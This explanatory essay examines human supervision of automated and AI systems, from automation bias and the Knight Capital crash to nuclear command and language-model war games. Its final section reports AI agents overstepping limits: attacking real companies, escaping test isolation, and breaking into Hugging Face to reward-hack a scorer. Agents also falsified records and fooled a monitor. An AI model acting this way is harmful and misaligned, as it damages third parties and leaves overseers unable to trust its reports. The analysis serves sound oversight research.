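The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor responding to a sudden alarm gets no such preparation and has to act on minimal information.

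Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if the owner installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, nobody can check its decisions in real time, so the supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

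Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, where that is impractical, practice regularly on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

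Her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies of industrial plants and cockpits, and it does not measure how quickly skill fades. But it makes a prediction that any owner can check. The first supervisors of an automated plant are former manual operators who still have their old skills, and their successors will not have those skills. So people may supervise a system well in its first five years and poorly in its twentieth, even if nobody has changed the software or the procedures. CISA's guidance, 42 years later, still lists loss of manual skill as a risk.

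### How often people accept a wrong answer

Supervisors who have kept their skills may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem that the machine did not flag (an error of omission).

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The experts worked under time pressure on half of the images each time. The AI improved their performance overall, but the researchers also found a 7% rate of automation bias, which they defined as replacing a correct first judgement with a wrong one after inaccurate advice. Time pressure made these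 errors larger but not more frequent.

Since no group repeated the task without AI, some of those reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency. But the rate is consistent with the 6–11% that an earlier review found across several medical fields. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%.

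Advice can also pull people part of the way towards an error. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. People typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice, but in one study family doctors assessing cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way. Suppose a doctor correctly estimates a risk at 40% and the AI wrongly estimates it at 60%. With a weight of 0.54, the doctor ends up at about 51%, so the review has roughly halved the AI's error. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to open a breaker, the reviewer can't settle on a point in between.

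The size of the effect varies with the people and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people switched from their own answer to an AI's incorrect one. The rate was 9.0% in a sample from the US military academy at West Point and 3.9% in a sample of the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

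Experiments on volunteers may exaggerate the risk of automation bias in a control room. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the positive studies that did the same found much weaker effects. Expertise and a stake in the answer help. But grid operators also face long, uneventful shifts, which short experiments do not reproduce.

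### Testing the supervisor

Because the published rates vary so much, an owner has to measure supervision on site. One way is to plant errors among the agent's recommendations and count how many the supervisors catch. If they catch all 30 of 30 planted errors, the 3/*n* rule used for agents shows only that they miss no more than about 10%. At a 10% miss rate, an agent that makes one error a day would get one past the supervisors about every ten days. Showing a miss rate of no more than 1% would take about 300 planted errors, all caught.

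Bainbridge objected to raising the failure rate artificially, because operators would then stop trusting the system. Running the test on a simulator, or telling operators that drills take place, avoids most of this problem. But people who expect a drill are probably more alert than usual, so the test will tend to overstate how well they normally supervise.

Approval records provide an easier check. If an agent errs in 1% of cases, its supervisors should reject about 10 of every 1,000 recommendations. If they reject none, they are almost certainly not reading the recommendations. Approval times are also informative. California's grid analysts used to average about three and a half minutes on each outage request. Good software could shorten that considerably, but a two-second approval is unlikely to involve independent judgement.

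To improve the results, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, asking them to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, keeping workloads low enough for them to think, and auditing a sample of approvals. According to *Trusting the Tool*, deciding first reduces over-reliance, though it adds time to every case. Bainbridge cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

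CISA suggests that operators request clear documentation of how an AI reached its output. But *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. Carlucci and colleagues describe a likely reason for the increase. Reviewers who read the AI's rationale first tend to confirm what it was trying to do, and even careful reviewers can do this. So a grid agent's explanation is most useful when it points to something the operator can check quickly, such as a meter reading.

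False alarms also undermine supervision. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 decisions a day, one of which is wrong. If it catches the wrong one but also flags 1% of the sound ones, it will raise about 11 alarms a day, about 10 of them false. An operator who learns that alarms are usually false will tend to dismiss the correct one too.

### When the machine is faster than its supervisor

An attentive and skilled supervisor may still be too slow. The harm done before a system stops is roughly:

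harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

The Wall Street trading firm Knight Capital demonstrated this on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, Knight had left an unused function in the software that routed its orders, and in late July it deployed new code incorrectly. When the market opened, some orders triggered the old function, which could not recognise when an order had been filled. In 45 minutes, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight acquired several billion dollars' worth of shares it did not want. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

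Estimates of the loss range from about $440 million to more than $460 million. Averaged over 45 minutes, that is about $10 million a minute, so five minutes of hesitation would cost about $50 million. The average is only a rough guide, because the final loss depended partly on the prices at which Knight could sell the shares, but it shows why an organization needs to decide who may stop a system, and how, before an emergency. The SEC found that Knight lacked sufficient written procedures to guide employees through a major technical incident, according to Finance Magnates.

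The software was ordinary automation, with no AI or goal of its own. An AI agent could create the same problem in any function where it acts faster than people review its actions. Carlucci and colleagues report that, where AI companies' published materials give a figure, a human reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the agent finishes the interaction. At Knight's average rate of loss, 30 minutes would have cost $300 million. Carlucci and colleagues propose slowing the agent down, or holding its output in a queue, until the reviewers can keep up.

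Knight also had not linked the account receiving the trades to automated controls on the firm's total financial exposure, the SEC found. Even a crude limit might have prevented most of the loss. At a steady pace, 4 million orders in 45 minutes is about 1,500 a second. A limit of 100 orders for every customer order would have stopped the router after 21,200 orders, or about 14 seconds. At the average rate, the loss by then would have been about $2.4 million.

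Such a brake operated during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. As selling accelerated, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in a leading stock-index future for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The timing does not prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the pause gave buyers a chance to return. No human supervisor could have assessed the market and ordered a halt that quickly. The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which later traded for as little as a cent.

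### Can automatic limits supervise better than people?

Some engineers would conclude from cases like these that well-designed automatic limits supervise better than people do, and they are right about fast, measurable dangers. A limit on exposure, voltage or temperature works equally well at any hour, and it stays just as strict after a year without incidents. Bainbridge herself accepted much of this, writing that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults because people cannot do so effectively.

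Automatic limits work best where stopping is safe. A stock exchange can suspend trading for five seconds with little disruption, but a power grid cannot pause because it has to match supply and demand continuously. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and pointed out that an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. If a function cannot stop safely, the limit has to transfer control to something that can keep it running, such as the conventional controls in Google's data centres.

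A limit also covers only the dangers its designers thought to measure. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that the worst infrastructure crises are those that no one has modelled, and that people still have an advantage in interpreting them and weighing different groups' interests. They add that stress and overload degrade human judgement in these crises, so the advantage depends on practice.

The most defensible arrangement is for machines to enforce limits at machine speed while people set the limits, investigate when one trips and decide whether to restart. People stay in command without having to react as fast as the machines, but they are also responsible for making sure the limits work. Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system is not working properly. A fault is hard to notice after a long quiet period, because a limit that has never tripped looks the same as one that somebody has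 disconnected. Operators can test a limit by tripping it on purpose when the conventional controls are ready to take over.

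## Deciding what AI may do in military and nuclear command

Nuclear command is the critical function where an error is hardest to undo, so it has the strongest case for human approval. A stock exchange can pause for five seconds and a data centre can return to its conventional controls, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Nuclear command also leaves little time for a human to decide. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less. By the time officers had detected and assessed an attack, a president might have only a few minutes to respond.

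The chain from detection to launch has six steps, and automation brings different gains and risks at each.

| Step | What automation offers | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors: satellites and radars look for launches | A constant watch that does not tire | Sunlight or a faulty part may look like a missile |
| Assessment: officers judge whether an attack is real | Comparison of many sensors within seconds | One shared fault may make a false alarm look confirmed |
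| Advice: commanders give the leader options | More options, worked out faster | A poor set of options, with no time to question it |
| Decision: the leader orders an attack or holds back | A response even if the leaders are dead | A mistaken order that nobody doubts |
| Transmission: a network carries the order | Orders that get through a damaged network | A false or garbled order that reaches every missile |
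| Launch: crews fire the weapons | Speed, and no dependence on surviving crews | Loss of the last people who could refuse |

Each minute that software saves on sensing or assessment gives the leader another minute to think. Saving time on the decision itself matters much less for a country with missile submarines at sea, because the submarines would probably survive an attack and could retaliate hours or days later. The pressure to decide quickly comes mainly from missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy might destroy on the ground.

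Keeping a person at the decision step does not protect against errors made earlier. A president who sees a false attack on the screen and hears only military options still makes the decision, but based on bad information that automation bias makes harder to question.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, had several false alarms within eight months. On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a large Soviet attack got into the live warning system. Screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces showed the attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, although the president was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack.

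On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a faulty chip worth less than a dollar put the digit 2 into messages that should have shown zero incoming missiles. Screens showed 2 missiles, then 220, and different command posts saw different figures. Bomber crews had started their engines before officers found that the sensors had detected no attack.

In all these cases the sensors were working, and the error arose between the sensors and the screens. People found it by bypassing the computer and checking the original source. An automatic check with its own connection to the sensors could have found it too. In 1979, people also helped cause the error, by running test data on equipment connected to the live system. NORAD later moved such tests to a separate facility.

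### Petrov's judgement in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty at a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed the error on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov's job was to assess warnings. He had no authority to launch anything, but his report would have shaped what the leadership believed. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, that the satellite system was too new to trust, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

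A rough calculation shows why the small number of missiles mattered. Suppose, purely for illustration, that on any given night the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. When an alarm sounds, it is then about 100 times as likely to be false as real. Suppose also that half of all false alarms would show only a handful of missiles, but only 1 in 100 real attacks would start that way. Then:

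odds that the alarm is false = 100 × (0.5 / 0.01) = 5,000 to 1

A computer could do this calculation, but only if its designers had thought of it and had been candid about how often their own system failed. Petrov considered that the warning system might be wrong, a possibility the system did not account for. But his post did not guarantee such judgement. Petrov later said that he had been far from certain, and thought that an officer with purely military training might have passed the warning on as real.

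### How automatic was Perimeter?

Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985, automated parts of the later steps. It was meant to ensure that the country could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Most of the public evidence comes from former Soviet officers and designers, whose accounts appear in the American analyst Bruce Blair's work from the 1990s and the journalist David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*.

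By these accounts, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as ground tremors and radiation, while the system checked whether the links to the military leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew would decide whether to launch special command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order. Missiles that received the order could fire without any action by their own crews.

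Perimeter's sensing, transmission and launch were largely automatic, but a bunker crew made the final decision. Hoffman reports that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, though some Russian accounts describe a more automatic system. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has not published how it works now, so outsiders cannot confirm that the crew still has the final decision.

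The crew was there so that someone could refuse to launch. Nobody knows how freely they could have refused while cut off from their commanders and surrounded by signs of nuclear war. But the system may also have reduced the risk of a launch on a false alarm. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible. Without it, the leader might have launched for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. Automating the last step could therefore give leaders more time to judge whether an attack was real.

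*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. This gives governments a reason to give up control. The benefit depends on the enemy knowing about the system, but the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret.

### Language models in simulated crises

None of these systems used a language model. If one enters the nuclear chain, it will most likely be at the advice step. Several researchers have tested how such models reason about escalation. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated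 crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

Payne's own study, from February 2026, used longer games and newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

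On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and told only that model that the move was unintended.

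The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with 14 games per model, if each model's game against itself counts twice, so 7% is one game and 14% is two. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from the accident rule. In one, the model had ordered strikes "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", and the simulated accident turned them into all-out war. Payne also found mutual nuclear signalling in 95% of games, but signalling includes alerts and posturing and does not require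 the use of a weapon.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its war games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and did not predict the escalation. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, but GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. A real warning of attack also comes with a deadline, so tests without time pressure may poorly predict a model's advice in an emergency.

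These game results do not give the probability that a model would fire a real weapon. The models faced no real consequences, and they were playing characters, at least one of whom was inclined to take risks. Every game ended with a winner, which may have made escalation more attractive. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that their effect is hard to separate from that of the other details.

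The objection is weaker when the model is an adviser, because an adviser's job is also to reason about a situation that someone has described. The most worrying result here may be that in about 650 moves, no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The most accommodating choice was to return to the starting position, which the models did 45 times. A leader whose adviser behaved like this might never see a compromise on the list of options.

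### Who may decide on nuclear use

International rules on AI in nuclear command focus on the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over that decision. The agreement was a political statement, not a treaty, and it set up no inspections. It also put no limit on AI in advice or in warning systems, where the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 arose.

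Congress adopted a similar principle the following month in the annual US defence act, and Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links the two. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the provision, Section 1638, as enacted. According to the text in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The text also covers the functioning of weapons and the checking of orders, but "should not" states a policy and is weaker than a ban. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

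A stricter rule has probably lapsed. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a 2024 White House framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" extended the rule to the assessment and advice that precede a decision. In June 2026, Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the memorandum behind this framework, together with its "associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the framework, and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. Trump also ordered a classified annex, so a similar rule may exist in secret. Section 1638 remains law because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum.

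In 2026, Congress was considering a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act would impose this ban. The committee left out a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. At the start of December, the ban on launch and detonation decisions was still a proposal.

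The UN General Assembly has passed non-binding resolutions on the subject. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In 2025 it adopted one on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, with the United States and Russia voting against.

### Autonomous weapons and the dispute with Anthropic

For other weapons, the main US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to DOD ManTech, a Defense Department site, an official described the 2023 changes as a clarification, including of which weapons need an extra senior review. Lawfare, a legal publication, explains that the directive bans no weapons and only determines which systems need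 that review, although many people inside and outside the department believe it bans some.

The directive therefore does not require a person to approve each strike, and the word "appropriate" leaves much to the department's judgment. The terms are also disputed, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

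In the June 2026 memorandum, Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The Senate committee's draft would settle some questions the directive leaves open. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and return to manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The committee also wants the Pentagon to assess whether AI is eroding essential military skills, the same decay Bainbridge predicted for industrial operators. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

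While officials were considering the rules, a dispute broke out over whether a supplier may set stricter ones. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. Liang calls these measures unprecedented.

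Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a private company should not have a veto. The two arguments are about different questions, since a model may be too unreliable for a task no matter who has the right to assign it. But they conflict in practice when the law permits a use that the developer considers unsafe. That may be the case here, because Directive 3000.09 does not ban fully autonomous weapons.

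In the June memorandum, Trump sided with the Pentagon on who should be able to shut off a military AI system. He instructed agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the armed forces depend. A supplier that could turn off a system during a battle would be a serious weakness, and an enemy might find a way to use the same switch. But a developer is often the first to learn of a dangerous fault in its own model, and under this policy it would have to persuade the government to act. The memorandum also requires that systems be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so the policy still allows a kill switch as long as the government controls it.

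### Can people command at machine speed?

The number of military decisions that involve machines will probably grow quickly. The Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to build up large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

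Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that human control of forces that rely on AI and unmanned weapons will become an illusion, even though a human will formally remain in the loop. They expect sensors and unmanned weapons to produce more decisions than people can make, and a delay in one decision to make the next ones out of date. Officers who can't slow the flow will improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each bundle contains, accept whatever the AI proposes, or change the system's settings without permission, for example by letting it handle more decisions alone.

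Their main real-world example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". Another said 36,000 more targets were waiting. Reviewing those would take one person 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. These accounts are evidence that human review can become a formality, but they come from individual users and do not show how often this happens. Commanders also chose this pace, since they could have slowed the bombing or added reviewers, so Lavender is weaker support for the claim that war will force people to work this fast.

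In *Losing the Loop*, written for the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) accept much of this diagnosis. They describe five levels of autonomy, from AI that only assists to systems that act alone across complex environments. They warn that AI may narrow a commander's choices before any human review begins, but they think good design can prevent the loss of control. Commanders would adjust the level of autonomy to the mission, allowing more when time is short and less when the stakes are high. A person would have to approve any escalation past a defined threshold, and the system would keep logs that others could audit.

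Neither side has tested its claims in an exercise. The proposal's adjustable level of autonomy is the kind of setting that Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to change without permission, and logs would reveal the change only afterwards. The setting would need a lock that officers under pressure could not release without approval from someone outside the battle. The threshold is also hard to define, because an enemy may see a major escalation in an action that the system classes as routine.

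Hill and Gerras go further and conclude that lethal systems without human intervention are probably inevitable. They add that an AI designed to consider risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI designed only to advise. That is possible, but they assume that the designers could specify compassion correctly and prove that the system had it.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects to how both the military and its critics talk about humans being "in the loop". A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance. An official can likewise describe almost any weapon as having a human in the loop by defining the task broadly enough, and the phrase sets no standard for what that person must understand or be able to do. DiNapoli instead proposes meaningful human control, which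 people would exercise at several stages, including designing a system and deciding where to use it.

This fits the weapons that Hill and Gerras are most clearly right about. A ship under attack by fast missiles may have seconds to respond, and for decades navies have used guns that can fire automatically in such cases. People control them by deciding beforehand when to switch them on, what they may shoot at and where. A mistake can still kill people, but the gun's range and ammunition limit the harm.

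Speed is a much weaker reason to give AI a role in nuclear launch, because a country whose forces can survive an attack does not have to respond within minutes. It is a stronger reason to use AI in missile warning. In 2020 the commander of NORAD told the Senate that some systems needed to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to work at "the speed of relevance", while people kept the decisions that ethics required them to make. That change makes sense for a warning system if the time saved goes to the officers who check whether the attack is real. A government can give them even more time by keeping enough of its weapons on submarines that it never has to launch on a warning alone.

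## Judging whether a system would act destructively

An owner who has limited an agent's authority still has to judge how the agent will use the authority it has left. An agent can cause destruction through error, through recklessness in pursuing an assigned task, or in pursuit of its own aims. These causes can look identical from outside, but they differ in what would have made the agent stop. A grid agent that cuts off a hospital may have used an out-of-date map, sacrificed the hospital to meet a target for line loads, or acted to keep the operators busy while it did something else.

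| Source of harm | What is wrong | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent's facts | Correct information |
| Recklessness | Its priorities, because the task outweighs the harm | An honest way to finish the task or abandon it |
| Aims of its own | Its goals | Neither of these, and the behaviour should carry over to other tasks |

Investigators can test whether a system would act destructively by replaying an incident from a chosen point with the facts changed. The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because models do not always write down everything that affects what they do.

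### Damage by mistake

The coding agent that deleted a company's production database did so against explicit instructions, but nothing suggests that it wanted to hurt the company. In a better-documented case from 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.7 attempt a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The exercise should have been cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration left it connected, and a real company had a name similar to the target's. Claude attacked the real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

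In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned that assumption. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This suggests that it had mistakenly thought the attack was authorised. Anthropic also calls the behaviour reckless, because the model attacked a company it believed to be real without checking whether it had permission. The model attacked the same company in four separate runs, so the behaviour was not random.

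Agents can also break something they depend on. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents knocked out an internal service that supplied them with software, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were using the service in unapproved ways, but the outage did not help them complete their tasks. A grid agent could similarly disable a control room by flooding a shared database with requests.

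### Eleven days in July 2026

The outage was a small part of a much larger incident. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it believed to be isolated, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. Agents that should have worked separately began exchanging messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a joint investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and about 700 joined the attack. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

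OpenAI gives the following dates in its technical report.

| Date | Event | Days since the agents got online |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet | 0 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 3–5 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 8 |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation | 11 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the intrusion | 12 |
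| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down the research model and its relatives | 15 |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed | 21 |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that the intrusion involved its own agents.

Eleven days is about 350 times as long as the 45 minutes that nearly ruined Knight Capital, and longer than the agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted. The break-in ended on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert, so even a perfect off switch pressed at the moment of the alert would have been too late to protect Hugging Face.

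Part of the delay came after people had noticed some of what the agents were doing. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders correctly traced it to the agents, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In the formula for harm, this delay counts as time spent deciding, which better sensors would not have shortened. The company has since reversed the default for its most severe alerts, so responders should now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

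OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That monitoring did not cover these tests. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and a warning helps only if somebody acts on it, as the June alert showed.

Other intrusions went unnoticed for longer. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April. The company reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, because its first search had missed the relevant records.

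Anyone who plans to cut the power when an agent misbehaves should therefore allow for days or months of undetected activity, until on-site tests support a shorter period. Outsiders may never hear of an incident. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), California and New York law requires disclosure only when an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident Booth describes.

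### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Most of the evidence about motive in this case points to recklessness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with aims of their own would have had as much reason to join in while working on an easy task as on a hard one. Agents stuck on a hard task may also have had more time to come across the other agents, but the task's difficulty would still be the cause.

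Greenblatt reports that within about four hours, the agents found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They then treated it as a risk that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the answer, so there was no such risk and the break-in at another company was unnecessary.

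A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But lack of information does not explain the attack, since some agents wrote that it was unethical and refused to take part. One paused because it had no authorisation, then carried on after another agent told it to go ahead.

A few findings suggest that the agents had something closer to aims of their own. Some abandoned their assigned tasks and collected access and credentials for the group. Others deliberately ended their own runs to gain information for the rest. Agents also falsified records of their actions in more than 7% of the transcripts investigators examined, although the falsifications they saw were easily noticed tests. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but a human investigator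 would have relied on the same records. These findings only weakly support independent aims, because the group's projects still grew out of the test, but they do show that an agent can drop its assigned task for a goal it picked up from other agents.

When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. Even so, if one run in ten had gone wrong without that protection, a hundredfold drop would leave one in 1,000, or about one a day for an owner who runs 1,000 tasks a day. An owner has to test the whole setup, including the instructions, software and permissions, because the same model can have very different failure rates in different setups.

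### When better information does not stop an attack

Anthropic initially described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it instead attributed all three to recklessness and to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The most serious of them involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly called the setting a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had responded to clues, so this kind of test suggests that its behavior was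 mainly due to error, while Mythos 5's was mainly due to recklessness.

An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. That may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most replays. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that case in the same depth, but it fits the idea that an agent is more dangerous when it has no honest way to end its task.

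Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had pursued goals beyond its task, coordinated with other agents or hidden its actions. This is evidence against the models having independent aims, but it comes from the company that built them, and METR has agreed to investigate separately. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

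In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so their real-world rate may be lower.

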